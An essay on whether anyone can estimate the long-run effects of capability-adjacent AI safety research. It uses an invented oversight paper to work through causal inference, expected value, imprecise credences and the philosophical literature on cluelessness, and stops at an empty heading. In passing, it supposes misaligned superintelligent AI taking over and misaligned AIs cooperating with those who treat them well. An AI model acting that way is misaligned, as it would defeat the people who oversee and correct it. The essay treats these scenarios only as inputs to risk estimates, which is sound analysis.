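# Cluelessness about the downstream effects of capability-adjacent AI research

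## What it means to estimate the effect of one research result

Capability-adjacent research is research that developers could use to make AI systems more capable, though that is not its aim, or not its only aim. Much AI safety research fits this description. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk, gives the example of truthfulness. Making a model more truthful partly means making it more accurate, and accuracy is useful for nearly everything. People who worry about advanced AI have therefore long argued over whether particular safety work does more to hasten dangerous systems than to make them safer. A prior question is whether anyone can estimate the long-run effect of a single paper or technique at all. Philosophers call the inability to do so "cluelessness".

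In an invented example, a safety team works on oversight, meaning the ways people check what a model is doing. The team's new method has a second model read the first model's answers during training and flag errors that human raters miss. The method catches more bad behaviour. It also gives a cleaner training signal, so a developer can cut training computation by a factor of 1.5 and reach the same performance. The team has drafted a paper and wants to know how it will affect when advanced AI arrives and how safe that AI is.

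### Two histories, one of them observed

The downstream effect of the paper is the difference between how things go with it and how they would have gone without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the difficulty with any such difference in general form. Take a unit *u*, which might be a pupil, a plot of land or a whole world. Write Y_t(u) for the outcome if the unit gets some treatment *t*, and Y_c(u) for the outcome if it gets the alternative *c*. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

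Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

and nobody can ever observe both terms. A ten-year-old who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also have spent it on the old one. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

He described two ways around the problem. The "scientific" solution is to assume that some things stay the same from one trial to the next. For example, someone who flicks a light switch on and off believes they have seen both outcomes, which is reasonable unless the light was already flickering by itself. The "statistical" solution is to expose some units to the treatment and others to the alternative, then estimate the average effect across the population instead of the effect on a single unit. Both solutions rely on assumptions that usually can't be tested.

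For the oversight paper, the scientific solution works well on the computing side, because a developer can train one model with the method and one without it, and treat the two runs as otherwise alike. But nobody can rerun the world without the paper to measure its wider effects. Researchers could in principle estimate an average effect by comparing thousands of past papers, but nobody assigns publication at random, and an average over ordinary papers may be a poor guide to the rare ones that change the field, which are the ones people worry about.

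Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some other cause. "Without the paper" could mean that the team publishes a year later, or publishes the oversight half and withholds the saving, or never does the work. Each comparison gives a different downstream effect. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a forum post about whether interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) speeds up AI progress, frames publication in the same way. It compares the effort that will go into exploiting a technique, and the results of that effort, with what would happen if the technique's author kept quiet. The post warns that even if engineers rush to exploit a safety finding and get a lot out of it, the work they would otherwise have done might have yielded as much or more.

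### Five links

An estimate of the oversight paper's effect depends on five links. Several concern the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given date) and the developers who build those systems.

1. Technical gain: how much computation the method saves at the scale of frontier training, on top of the other methods already in use there.
2. Adoption: which frontier developers would use the method, how soon, and in how much of their training.
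3. Lead time, or how much earlier the result became available than it would have if its authors had not produced it: who else was close to the same idea, and when they would have got there.
4. Date shift, or how much earlier or later a stated AI milestone arrives because of the result: how far progress towards that milestone depends on computation, as against money, data, chips and people.
5. Value: how much better or worse it is for the milestone to come at the new date, and how much harm the improved oversight prevents.

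The technical gain is the easiest of these to quantify because it has a unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a technique could cut training computation with no loss of performance. If a training run that took 15 million chip-hours now takes 10 million, the gain is 1.5. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used this unit to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. They took a model trained with an amount of computation C and measured its performance with the technique added. They then estimated C′, the training computation needed to match that performance without the technique. The gain is C′/C.

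Even this number depends on the benchmark as well as the technique, and on what else the developer is doing. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early product of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. Davidson and colleagues put its gain above 3,900 on instruction-following but found none on many other language tests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured well-known improvements to small language models one at a time. Most were worth less than a factor of 2, so the invented 1.5 is a respectable result. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7, but the improvements together delivered 7.9. They also found that some gains grow with the size of the training run, so a test on a small model can understate what a frontier developer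 would get.

Informal arguments tend to rely most on lead time. In *Project Proposal*, a forum post from when GPT-2 was a current dual-use concern, a safety researcher gave what they considered the best argument for not worrying about capabilities: someone else will probably do the same work anyway, likely within six months. More than once, they had dropped an ambitious capabilities project and then seen someone else carry it out soon afterwards. This is evidence, but it comes from one person's memory, and they acknowledged having some motive to regard the projects as harmless.

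Estimating a date shift requires more than the first three quantities. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, training computation grows by a factor of 1.5 in about three and a half months. This would be the date shift if every frontier developer adopted the method at once, nobody else would ever have found it, and only computation mattered. Slow adoption or a short lead time would shrink it. But a commenter on *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* argued that the larger effects are indirect. People see promise in a result, invest more, and found companies, and the resulting competition drives the search for further capabilities. These effects need not be proportional to the factor of 1.5 and may be largely unrelated to it.

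The safety benefit of a result is no easier to estimate than the harm from an earlier date. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that, across common chat models, scores on many safety benchmarks rose with a measure of general capability, so a better score on one of them may show only that the model is more capable. Work that improves safety in one way can also add risk in another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques, which make a system do what its operators intend, raise the risk of catastrophic misuse when the operators are malicious.

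### Size, sign and the path of an error

The sign of a downstream effect is whether it is good or bad on balance, which is a separate question from its size. Someone might be confident that the oversight paper brings a milestone forward by one to ten days but have no idea whether this is bad. Or they might be sure that any acceleration is bad without knowing whether the paper causes an hour of it or a year.

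Where several outcomes are possible, the usual way to combine them is expected value, the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. A 60% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 40% chance of a harm worth 5 has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If the harm is worth 20 instead, the expected value is −2, even though the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes are unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* shows the same thing with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. With one set of values for being wet, dry or encumbered, taking it has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. With another set that ranks the outcomes in the same order, leaving it at home is better, 4.4 to 4. Judging whether the oversight paper does good on balance therefore requires estimating how large its benefits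 and harms are, not just ranking them by importance.

Errors build up in the magnitudes. Suppose an analyst multiplies four figures to get from the technical gain to the harm of an earlier date, and each figure could be too high by a factor of three. If all four are too high by that much, the product is too high by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by closer to a factor of nine. That is still the difference between a date shift of one day and one of more than a week.

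Some errors do less damage than others, though. Let S be the safety benefit of the oversight method if every frontier developer used it, D the number of weeks by which full use would bring the milestone forward, and v the harm done by each of those weeks. If a fraction A of developers adopt the method, a crude estimate of the total is

A × (S − D × v)

With S = 3, D = 1 and v = 2, the bracket equals +1. Halving the adoption estimate halves the answer but doesn't change its sign, because the safety benefit and the harm both come through the same developers. If the true value of v is 4, however, the bracket equals −1, and estimating the other figures more carefully won't correct that error.

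The formula assumes that developers adopt both halves of the paper together, but a developer could take the saving and skip the oversight. The halves may also differ in how soon someone else would find them. Many teams are looking for cheaper training and might find the saving within months, while perhaps nobody else is working on this way of catching errors. In that case, the harm would mostly last months, and the benefit could last much longer.

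### Two views of what an estimate could be

On one view, a rough estimate is possible and useful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that safety researchers measure how much a method improves their safety goal, measure its effect on proxies for general capability, such as image classification accuracy, and aim for a better balance between the two. Its example is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data. Better image classifiers tend to be better at this too, but some methods improve it without making the classifier much more accurate. *Misalignment or misuse?* likewise recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of dual-use risk. These proposals focus on the technical gain, and estimating a date shift from a benchmark score would take many more steps. But the view doesn't require precision. If the largest defensible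 date shift for the oversight paper were a single day, a very rough figure for the safety benefit might be enough.

The opposing view holds that no number is justified, because an expected value needs a probability for each outcome and the evidence may not supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), counts imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 5, if the evidence fits any probability of benefit from 30% to 70%, the expected value lies anywhere from −0.5 to 5.5, and the evidence does not justify picking the middle of that range. Philosophers who think most long-run effects are like this call the problem complex cluelessness.

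Both camps accept that the figures are rough. They disagree about whether evidence can reduce the uncertainty about the later links enough to determine the effect's sign or show that its size is negligible. *Project Proposal* reports knowing of no thorough attempt to find out, suspects that motivated reasoning contributed to this, and suggests that one to four people spend up to two years on the question if it proves tractable.

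Different kinds of evidence bear on different links.

| Kind of evidence | Links it can reach | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | Technical gain | Affordable runs are far smaller than frontier runs |
| Historical records of use and independent discovery | Adoption, lead time | Work inside companies leaves few public traces |
| Case histories | Adoption, lead time, sometimes date shift | Each has only one observed history |
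| Forecasts and surveys | Adoption, date shift, value | Worth only as much as the judges' track record |
| Quantitative models | Date shift, value | The inputs come from elsewhere or from guesswork |
| Philosophical argument | Value, and whether the whole chain yields an expected value | Supplies no magnitudes |

The team with the draft can measure its own technical gain before publishing, but data on adoption and lead time exist only afterwards. To estimate those before publication, the team has to use figures from other people's papers and assume that its own paper is similar enough, which is again Holland's untestable assumption.

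## The philosophical argument from cluelessness

Even good figures for adoption and lead time would cover only a small part of the effects of publishing the oversight paper. Some readers will change jobs because of it. Others will stay late to discuss it and catch a different train home. A few will have children they would not otherwise have had, and those children's lives will have effects for as long as there are people. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman used this idea to object to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends entirely on how good its consequences are.

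*The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell, 2023) reconstructs the argument from three premises. The first is that we have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be. The second is that if consequentialism is true, those effects determine what we ought to do. The third is that an adequate ethical theory must guide action, so it can't rest on reasons nobody can know. The conclusion is that consequentialism is inadequate. Chappell adapts an example from Lenman in which a doctor, many centuries ago, saves a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

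The MIT ethics course handout *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* emphasises "identity-affecting" actions, which change who comes to exist. Many of the most morally significant actions are identity-affecting, and a very large number of trivial actions help to bring them about. The effects anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total.

Chappell thinks it is a mistake to demand guidance from consequentialism when we are clueless. Suppose the fate of the world depends on whether you pull a lever left or right, and you have no clue which way saves it. The fate of the world still matters, and you are just in a bad position. This reply may rescue consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't help a team that wants to estimate the downstream effects of its research. Such a team needs to examine the premise that it knows nothing about those effects.

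### Why far effects neither fade nor balance out

Greaves gives the main reply to Lenman on that premise in *Cluelessness* (2016). She points out that the problem also affects non-consequentialists, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. She then distinguishes two senses in which one act can have better consequences than another. An act is objectively better if its consequences over all time are in fact better, and subjectively better if its expected value is higher given the agent's credences (degrees of belief expressed as probabilities).

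Greaves largely agrees with Lenman about objective betterness. The team could infer from the foreseeable effects that publishing is objectively better only if it assumed that all the other effects combined would not reverse that conclusion. She considers two defences of this assumption and rejects both.

In 1973, J. J. C. Smart compared the effects of an act to ripples on a pond, which shrink as they spread. G. E. Moore had suggested something like this in 1903. Greaves answers with the case of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people's journeys by a few seconds, which changes who runs into whom, and sooner or later changes when some couple conceives a child. A different sperm reaches the egg and a different person is born. Everything that person does that the other child would not have done is an effect of stopping to help. The number of people whose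 identities are changed in this way grows with each generation.

The other defence, that far effects are large but the good and the bad should cancel, fails because the sum of such effects tends to grow with their number, as in a random walk. Suppose an act has *n* independent far effects, each equally likely to add +1 or −1 to the value of the world. Each effect has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent effects add up, so their sum, S_n, has a variance of *n* and a standard deviation of √n. Its average distance from zero is about 0.8√n, which is 8 for 100 effects, 80 for 10,000, and 800 for a million. The sum does shrink as a share of *n*, which may be why cancellation sounds plausible, but the relevant comparison is with the foreseeable benefit, which stays fixed as the sum grows past it.

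If the foreseeable benefit of publishing is worth 10 and there are 10,000 far effects of this kind, publishing has only about a 54% chance of turning out better overall. With a million such effects, the chance is about 50.4%. Greaves concludes that nobody can justifiably have a credence much above 50% that one act is objectively better than another.

### Why they can still drop out of an expected value

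The expected value of publishing in this example, however, stays at 10, because the average of S_n is zero no matter how large *n* becomes. This result depends on treating +1 and −1 as equally likely for each far effect, an assumption Greaves has to defend.

In her argument, helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century when walking past would not. Each such story has an exact counterpart with the acts swapped, and the agent has no reason to think either story more likely. If the agent gives the two equal credence, the possibility of a dictator does not affect the difference in expected value between the acts. This is simple cluelessness, and the agent can decide on the foreseeable effects alone.

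Lenman had already objected that such reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which requires equal credences wherever the evidence doesn't favour one possibility over another. In its general form the principle contradicts itself. If someone is about to draw a book from an unfamiliar shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" seems to give red a probability of a half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it a tenth. Many philosophers have abandoned the principle for this reason.

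Greaves replies that the contradiction refutes only the unrestricted version. People rightly use something like the principle for a coin they know nothing about, and medical statisticians use it when they begin an analysis with a "flat" prior that favours no result. She admits that nobody knows how to state the correct restriction. She relies on the judgement that the principle clearly applies to exact mirror images, which seems right. Someone who was 90% confident that helping old ladies produces dictators, while admitting they had no reason to think so, would be making an obvious mistake.

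Some replies to Lenman use no such principle. Chappell argues that consequences nobody can know give us no reason to choose one act over another, so nothing opposes the reasons we do know. Saving a life also matters just as much in absolute terms, however large the unknown consequences are. Burch-Brown (2014) uses statistical theory in *Clues for consequentialists* to argue that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, which is enough to recommend strategies based on them.

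The oversight paper's effects on who happens to meet whom are a case of simple cluelessness. Two strangers might share a taxi after a talk about the paper, marry, and have a grandchild who starts a war. If the team had withheld the paper, the two would have met other people and had different grandchildren. The team has no reason to think that either set of grandchildren would be more likely to start a war.

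### Three conditions for the harder kind

Other far effects have no mirror image. Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets and ranks high with effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with the resources they give. Charity evaluators count the deaths that the nets avert. But averting child deaths also affects the size of the population, perhaps by more than the number of children saved and perhaps by less, because parents may respond by having fewer children. Whether a larger population would be good or bad is disputed too, with serious arguments on each side. Greaves calls the resulting predicament complex cluelessness. It arises between two acts when three conditions hold:

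1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the second.
2. There are some reasons to think the reverse.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Here the first act is publishing the oversight paper and the second is withholding it. The method catches errors that human raters miss, and would do so for almost any developer that used it. That is a systematic reason to expect publishing to have better consequences, unless the improvement only reflects greater general capability, in which case the first condition may not hold.

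On the other side, the method cuts training computation by a factor of 1.5. Developers that adopt it can train more capable models on the same budget, which leaves less time for other safety work before a dangerous milestone. This reason is also systematic, but it may not meet the "substantially" requirement in the second condition. The saving might mostly disappear when a developer combines it with techniques already in use, or another group might be three weeks from publishing the same method. The second condition would then fail, and the team would face ordinary uncertainty about a benefit with a small downside.

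The third condition is the hardest to test. Evidence for the safety benefit comes from error rates in training runs, while evidence about the harm of an earlier date comes from beliefs about what governments, companies and researchers would do with an extra week. The two can't be measured in a common unit. Still, comparing them doesn't always require precise weights. If the largest defensible harm were smaller than the smallest defensible benefit, the benefit would clearly outweigh the harm. Whether the third condition holds therefore depends on the evidence available at the time, and it could stop holding as the evidence improves.

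Some people respond to the standoff by putting the probability that publishing is good on balance at 50%. Greaves rejects this on the grounds that no plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial merely because the arguments are inconclusive. The problem in the red book example also arises here. Dividing the possibilities into "good" and "bad" suggests a probability of one half for each, but someone who splits "bad" into harm through haste and harm through misuse has three possibilities and gives "good" a probability of one third.

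### Whether the two kinds come apart

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases. Even helping the old lady may be a complex case. Perhaps old ladies tell their grandchildren about kind strangers, and the stories make the children more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism. This systematic tendency would then raise the same arguments about bednets and population. Yim expects social science and psychology to find such tendencies in most acts that affect other people.

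The oversight paper brings together engineers who care about training models, so the people who meet because of it are not a random sample. Some of those meetings will lead to safety projects and others to companies that advance capabilities. The effects of these meetings therefore tend in one or more directions rather than being purely random.

Yim's argument works against classifying whole acts as simple or complex, but it is weaker against classifying the effects of an act. The engineers' new companies count among the reasons to be weighed, while the possibility of a grandchild who starts a war is still balanced by a matching possibility on the other side and drops out. The more awkward consequence is that nearly every act then involves complex cluelessness, so there is no special reason to treat publishing the paper as a hard case.

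In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, published in *Ergo*, Friederich (2025) tries to explain the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness by how an act brings about its effects. He begins by loosening Greaves's account of simple cluelessness. Helping the old lady does raise the probability of befriending her or falling in love with her son, so the possible consequences of helping and not helping don't match exactly. He suggests it is enough for simple cluelessness that there is no reason to expect the unforeseeable consequences of either act to be substantially better.

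He then borrows the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causal links. A link is sensitive if small changes in the background circumstances would break it, and insensitive if it would survive many such changes. The link between smoking and lung cancer is fairly insensitive because it holds for people with all sorts of lives and genes. The link between helping an old lady and the birth of a particular child, whom Friederich calls Max, is sensitive because it holds only if countless other things happen exactly as they did. In his view, simple cluelessness typically concerns sensitive links, and it is arbitrary to single out one of the innumerable contributing acts as the cause of Max. Complex cluelessness typically concerns several insensitive links that have opposing effects.

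He allows exceptions, such as the case of Alice, who is hurrying to catch a boat and comes to a fork with no signpost. Her choice of road reliably determines whether she reaches the harbour, so the link is insensitive, but her cluelessness is simple because she has no reason to favour either road.

Some of a paper's influence is sensitive to small details of circumstance, and some is not. Cheaper training lets a developer do more of it, regardless of who runs the company or other incidental details. Whether this paper changes the date of a milestone depends on more circumstances, above all on how close its rivals are, but they are few enough that someone could investigate them. Other effects could depend on chance encounters. For example, an engineer might read the paper on a delayed flight, sit next to an investor and found a company that starts a race. This link is about as sensitive as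 the one that produced Max.

Friederich's account implies that the team could ignore the engineer, which seems too quick. The story depends on a delayed flight, but the opposite story, in which the team withholds the paper, is weaker because an unpublished paper can't inspire a passenger. Publication makes such episodes more likely in general, even though each one depends on luck. An effect can therefore be sensitive in Lewis's sense and still not cancel out. For an estimate, the useful test is whether the act changes the probability of that type of outcome, and sensitivity is only a rough guide to this.

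Friederich more practically suggests studying insensitive side effects one at a time. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, did this for the Against Malaria Foundation. It examined whether the foundation's nets breed insecticide resistance in mosquitoes, distort local markets for nets, cause problems of unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and judged none of these likely to outweigh the benefits. Research into solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is harder to assess. It might lead to a technology that limits warming, or politicians might cut emissions less because they expect to have that technology. Researchers have no past record to consult, and even a small trial could weaken the resolve to cut emissions. Friederich thinks most attempts to reduce existential risk are like this, including attempts to shape advanced AI by leading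 its development, which could produce advanced AI before anyone knows how to avoid disaster.

The oversight paper falls between the two cases, because it has no record of its own but earlier papers do.

### What to do when the probabilities disagree

Greaves describes one way to represent complex cluelessness. A probability function is a consistent assignment of probabilities to every possibility. When the evidence doesn't single out one function, a rational agent keeps all the functions that fit the evidence equally well, and this set is called the agent's representor. In a case of cluelessness, the act with the highest expected value depends on which function in the representor is used.

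An invented representor for the oversight paper could contain just two probability functions. As in the earlier formula, let the safety benefit be 3 and the date shift be one week, with every developer adopting the method. The harm per week is either 2 or 4, and the functions differ only in how likely they make each figure. The optimistic function gives a harm of 4 a probability of 25%, so the expected harm is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5 and the value of publishing is 3 − 2.5 = +0.5. The pessimistic function gives it 75%, so the expected harm is 3.5 and the value of publishing is −0.5. Withholding is worth 0 under both functions.

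The team could also wait a year. By then others may have found much of the saving, and developers may have settled on worse oversight methods. If the delay reduces the benefit to 0.95 and the date shift to 0.3 weeks, waiting is worth 0.95 − 0.3 × 2.5 = +0.2 on the optimistic function and 0.95 − 0.3 × 3.5 = −0.1 on the pessimistic one.

Greaves offers three criteria for choosing with a representor:

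- **Liberal:** an act is permissible unless some other act has higher expected value on every function.
- **Restrictive:** an act is permissible only if no other act has higher expected value on any function.
- **Supervaluational:** an act is definitely permissible if no other act does better on any function, and definitely impermissible if every function ranks some other act above it. In all other cases there is no fact of the matter.

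(Her accepted manuscript has "all" where the first half of the supervaluational criterion has "any" here, but her discussion of cluelessness only works with "any".)

| Option | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Liberal | Restrictive | Supervaluational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +0.5 | −0.5 | Permissible | Impermissible | Indeterminate |
| Publish in a year | +0.2 | −0.1 | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
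| Withhold | 0 | 0 | Permissible | Impermissible | Indeterminate |

Under the liberal criterion, the team may do anything on the list. Greaves thinks this is too permissive to explain why cluelessness is uncomfortable. Buridan's ass, choosing between two equally good bales of hay, may also take either, and can reasonably just pick one. The restrictive criterion forbids every option, which makes the choice a dilemma, but if all the options are equally forbidden, the team may as well pick one at random again. Greaves thinks the supervaluational criterion comes closest to explaining the discomfort, because the team wants to act permissibly, but there is no settled fact about which options are permissible.

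Each of the three criteria can still guide a choice in some cases where the functions disagree about the sign. Suppose the team can publish the oversight half without the saving, and a fifth of developers adopt it. The date doesn't move, so this option is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on both functions. That is higher than any option in the table on either function, so all three criteria select it. If only a tenth adopt it, its value falls to 0.3. The liberal criterion then also permits publishing everything, which is worth 0.5 on the optimistic function. The team's choice now depends on an estimate of adoption, which is much easier to study than the harm of moving the date by a week.

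### Mogensen's argument from the maximality rule

Greaves's liberal criterion is better known as the maximality rule, and Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, draws an uncomfortable conclusion from it. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. By GiveWell's 2018 estimate, the malaria charity could save a young child's life for roughly $4,500, so effective altruists find it easy to choose the malaria charity.

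Mogensen argues that it isn't. He claims that, on any reasonable probability function, almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from the very long run. If the future could contain an enormous number of lives, even a minute change in the probability of human extinction outweighs the children saved and the wishes granted. Bednets may affect that probability through population, economic growth, the environment and the pace of invention, and the evidence on these effects is thin and contradictory. A rational person's representor should therefore include some probability function on which donating to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value. By the maximality rule, a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bednets.

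Mogensen extends the argument to projects aimed directly at the far future, such as spreading awareness of the dangers of AI and synthetic biology. He finds no good evidence that such efforts achieve their ultimate aims, and no prospect of getting any. He expects that a donor who follows the maximality rule will not be obliged to support them either.

He admits that the weak point is the width of the representor. Philosophers have no accepted account of how widely credences should spread given a body of evidence, so he can't prove that the spread includes a function favouring Make-A-Wish, and he appeals to intuition instead. His claim about stakes is easier to accept for the oversight paper than for bednets, because the paper bears directly on when dangerous systems arrive and how well people can control them. His claim about width is still open, because a representor that includes only date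 shifts of less than a day might contain no function on which publishing does harm.

The rule has faults, several of which Mogensen lists. In the table, it permits waiting a year, although neither function ranks that option first. A stricter rule, which he confusingly calls the liberal rule, permits only acts that at least one function ranks first, so it would forbid waiting. Another, Γ-maxmin, ranks each act by its worst expected value and would require the team to withhold. Mogensen thinks rationality can't require that much pessimism.

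The philosopher Adam Elga found a stranger result, that the maximality rule can let you turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers you two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But if your credence in the claim is spread widely enough, each bet alone has negative expected value on some probability function, so the rule lets you refuse the first and then the second.

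The maximality rule also ignores relevant information. The forum post *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* describes someone whose probability that an AI pause would reduce existential risk runs from 0.45 to 0.65. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, the expected value of a pause runs from −0.1 to +0.3. Three quarters of that range favours the pause, yet the rule treats the case as if the probability functions were evenly split. In the discussion of another post, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, one participant wants to explore whether we can learn anything useful from a representor beyond what all its functions agree on. That would help the oversight team, but it would require some way of weighting the functions, which representors were meant to avoid.

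Chappell worries that imprecise credences may imply that we have as much reason to support a *For* Malaria Foundation as the real Against Malaria Foundation, which would count against the assumptions that lead to this conclusion. Mogensen claims only that nobody has ruled out the maximality rule, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are true anyway. He lacks a decision theory that supports those rankings without understating the uncertainty.

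### Settling on a number

Orthodox Bayesians reject the representor and hold that a rational agent always has a definite credence, however rough, and acts on the resulting expected value. Greaves presents this view as the sceptic's response to complex cluelessness and concedes that it may be correct. Elga's bets support this view, because an agent with one definite credence would always accept at least one of them.

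A researcher who gives the higher harm figure a probability of 40% gets an expected harm of 2.8 and a value of +0.2 for publishing now. Waiting a year is worth 0.95 − 0.3 × 2.8 = +0.11 and withholding is worth 0, so this researcher publishes now. A colleague with the same evidence who settles on 60% gets −0.2 for publishing now and −0.01 for waiting, and so withholds. Orthodox Bayesians who allow some freedom in choosing credences can call both of them rational. The reply gives each researcher a decision, but the sign of the estimate now depends on the credence the researcher chose, so it is not evidence about the paper's effect.

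Chappell avoids paralysis differently, by keeping the initial judgement that saving a life is good until someone shows how to revise it. This works best where one effect is obvious and the rest are obscure. There is no such default for the oversight paper, because the same training runs show both the errors caught and the computation saved, so the visible evidence already counts both for and against the work.

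The forum post *Should you go with your best guess* also defends refusing to settle on a number. It argues that indeterminate degrees of belief can often be a rational way to describe uncertainty, which would make the best guess optional. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, connects cluelessness with how easily a credence would shift. A researcher may have a definite credence of 40% and also expect that one more week of reading could move it to 65%. By contrast, no amount of reading about coins would shift a 50% credence that a fair coin will land heads. A researcher whose credence is fragile has good reason to look for more evidence before deciding, at least when that evidence is easy to get.

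Greaves ends her paper less sure of the problem than she was at the start. Choosing a job, having children and giving up caffeine all seem to meet her three conditions, yet most people make these choices without much anguish. Either effective altruists' anguish is misplaced, or the three conditions don't identify its source. One difference between these everyday choices and the oversight team's is that a person who takes the wrong job usually finds out and can quit. The team can't withdraw a technique that other developers have learned, and may never find out whether withdrawing it would have been better. The team also can't be sure it has listed every consequence worth weighing, a difficulty philosophers call unawareness, and assigning precise credences to the listed consequences doesn't account for the missing ones.

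## Consequences nobody has thought of

The two probability functions in the oversight team's representor gave different probabilities for a harm, but both used the same list of possible harms. A real team has no such list because of unawareness, which covers both the consequences of publishing that nobody has thought of and those that people have thought of only in outline. An example of the second kind is "the companies race harder", which fits thousands of quite different futures.

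In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that because of these gaps, nobody has a justified best guess about the total consequences of their actions. *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the case as three premises about preferences based on impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone an act affects, however distant in space or time.

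The normative premise sets a standard of justification. To prefer publishing to withholding on impartial grounds, the team needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of itself, able to work through every possible consequence, would give publishing the higher expected value. It isn't enough that publishing looks good by some rule of thumb. (He admits that it is unclear what exactly it means to have expectations about an idealised self.)

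The conceptual premise is that someone whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no argument for expecting their idealised self to rank publishing above, below or equal to withholding. That person shouldn't assign precise expected values or force themselves to make a rougher best guess. The empirical premise is that our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

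If all three are true, nobody is justified, on impartial grounds, in preferring any action to any other. The team asked only about publishing and withholding, but this conclusion covers every choice, including whether to leave research altogether. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Honesty and compassion, for example, can still guide someone who is clueless about total consequences.

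He expects the most useful criticism to target the normative premise and the ban on best guesses, partly because he finds them relatively confusing. The empirical premise matters more for estimating a paper's effects. The conceptual premise doesn't apply to someone who understands the consequences in enough detail.

### Turning vague outcomes into a range

DiGiovanni replaces ordinary expected value with "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which is a set of numbers instead of a single one. He builds it in four steps:

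1. List the hypotheses about the future that you have thought of, and add a "catch-all" for every possible world they leave out. His sample list has three entries: misaligned superintelligent AI takes over, superintelligent AI aligned with fairly benevolent people takes over, and the same with fairly malevolent people.
2. Split each hypothesis into more specific versions. A misaligned AI that takes over might fill the reachable universe with paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of it.
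3. Give each version a precise value, but keep a whole set of probability distributions over the versions, because the evidence doesn't say how likely each one is. One distribution might give the paperclips 80% and the 1% concession 20%, and another might reverse those figures.
4. Calculate the expected value of the strategy under every distribution in the set, and keep all the answers.

One strategy then counts as better than another only if it does better under every distribution, as in the maximality rule.

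A coarse hypothesis can change the sign of a paper's estimated value, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the paperclip future is worth 0 and the concession future is worth 1. An AI takeover is then worth 0.2 under one distribution and 0.8 under the other. If the oversight paper makes takeover one percentage point less likely, and what happens instead is worth 0.5, the paper is worth 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.2) = +0.003 under the first distribution and 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.003 under the second. The paper reduces the chance of takeover by the same amount under both distributions, so the sign changes only because "takeover" lumps together futures of very different value.

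The obvious remedy, using finer categories, is hard to apply because ten yes-or-no features already produce 1,024 categories, each needing a probability and a value. DiGiovanni's example is campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. Suppose you knew that it was hard to tell whether an AI system has experiences, that most people wanted tight control over AI, and that misaligned AIs tended to cooperate with those who treated them well. You would still struggle to weigh the cruelty the campaign might prevent against the danger of loosening control over AI.

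The catch-all raises a different problem, because people don't come across considerations at random. People with a bias towards action more readily think of reasons why a project will help, while people with some kinds of risk aversion more readily think of reasons why it will backfire. What people read and whom they talk to also affects which considerations they think of. Suppose the oversight team has thought of seven considerations in favour of publishing and three against, all equally weighty. If the team is equally good at noticing both kinds, the full set probably leans towards publishing too. If it is three times as likely to notice favourable considerations, its list suggests that the full set has about 2.3 in favour for every 3 against. The team doesn't know that ratio and could be wrong about it in either direction, so correcting for bias widens the range at both ends.

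A team that learns of a harm it had missed should presumably become more pessimistic about whatever else it has missed, but how much more depends on how likely it was to notice such a harm.

### A safety agenda whose value changes sign

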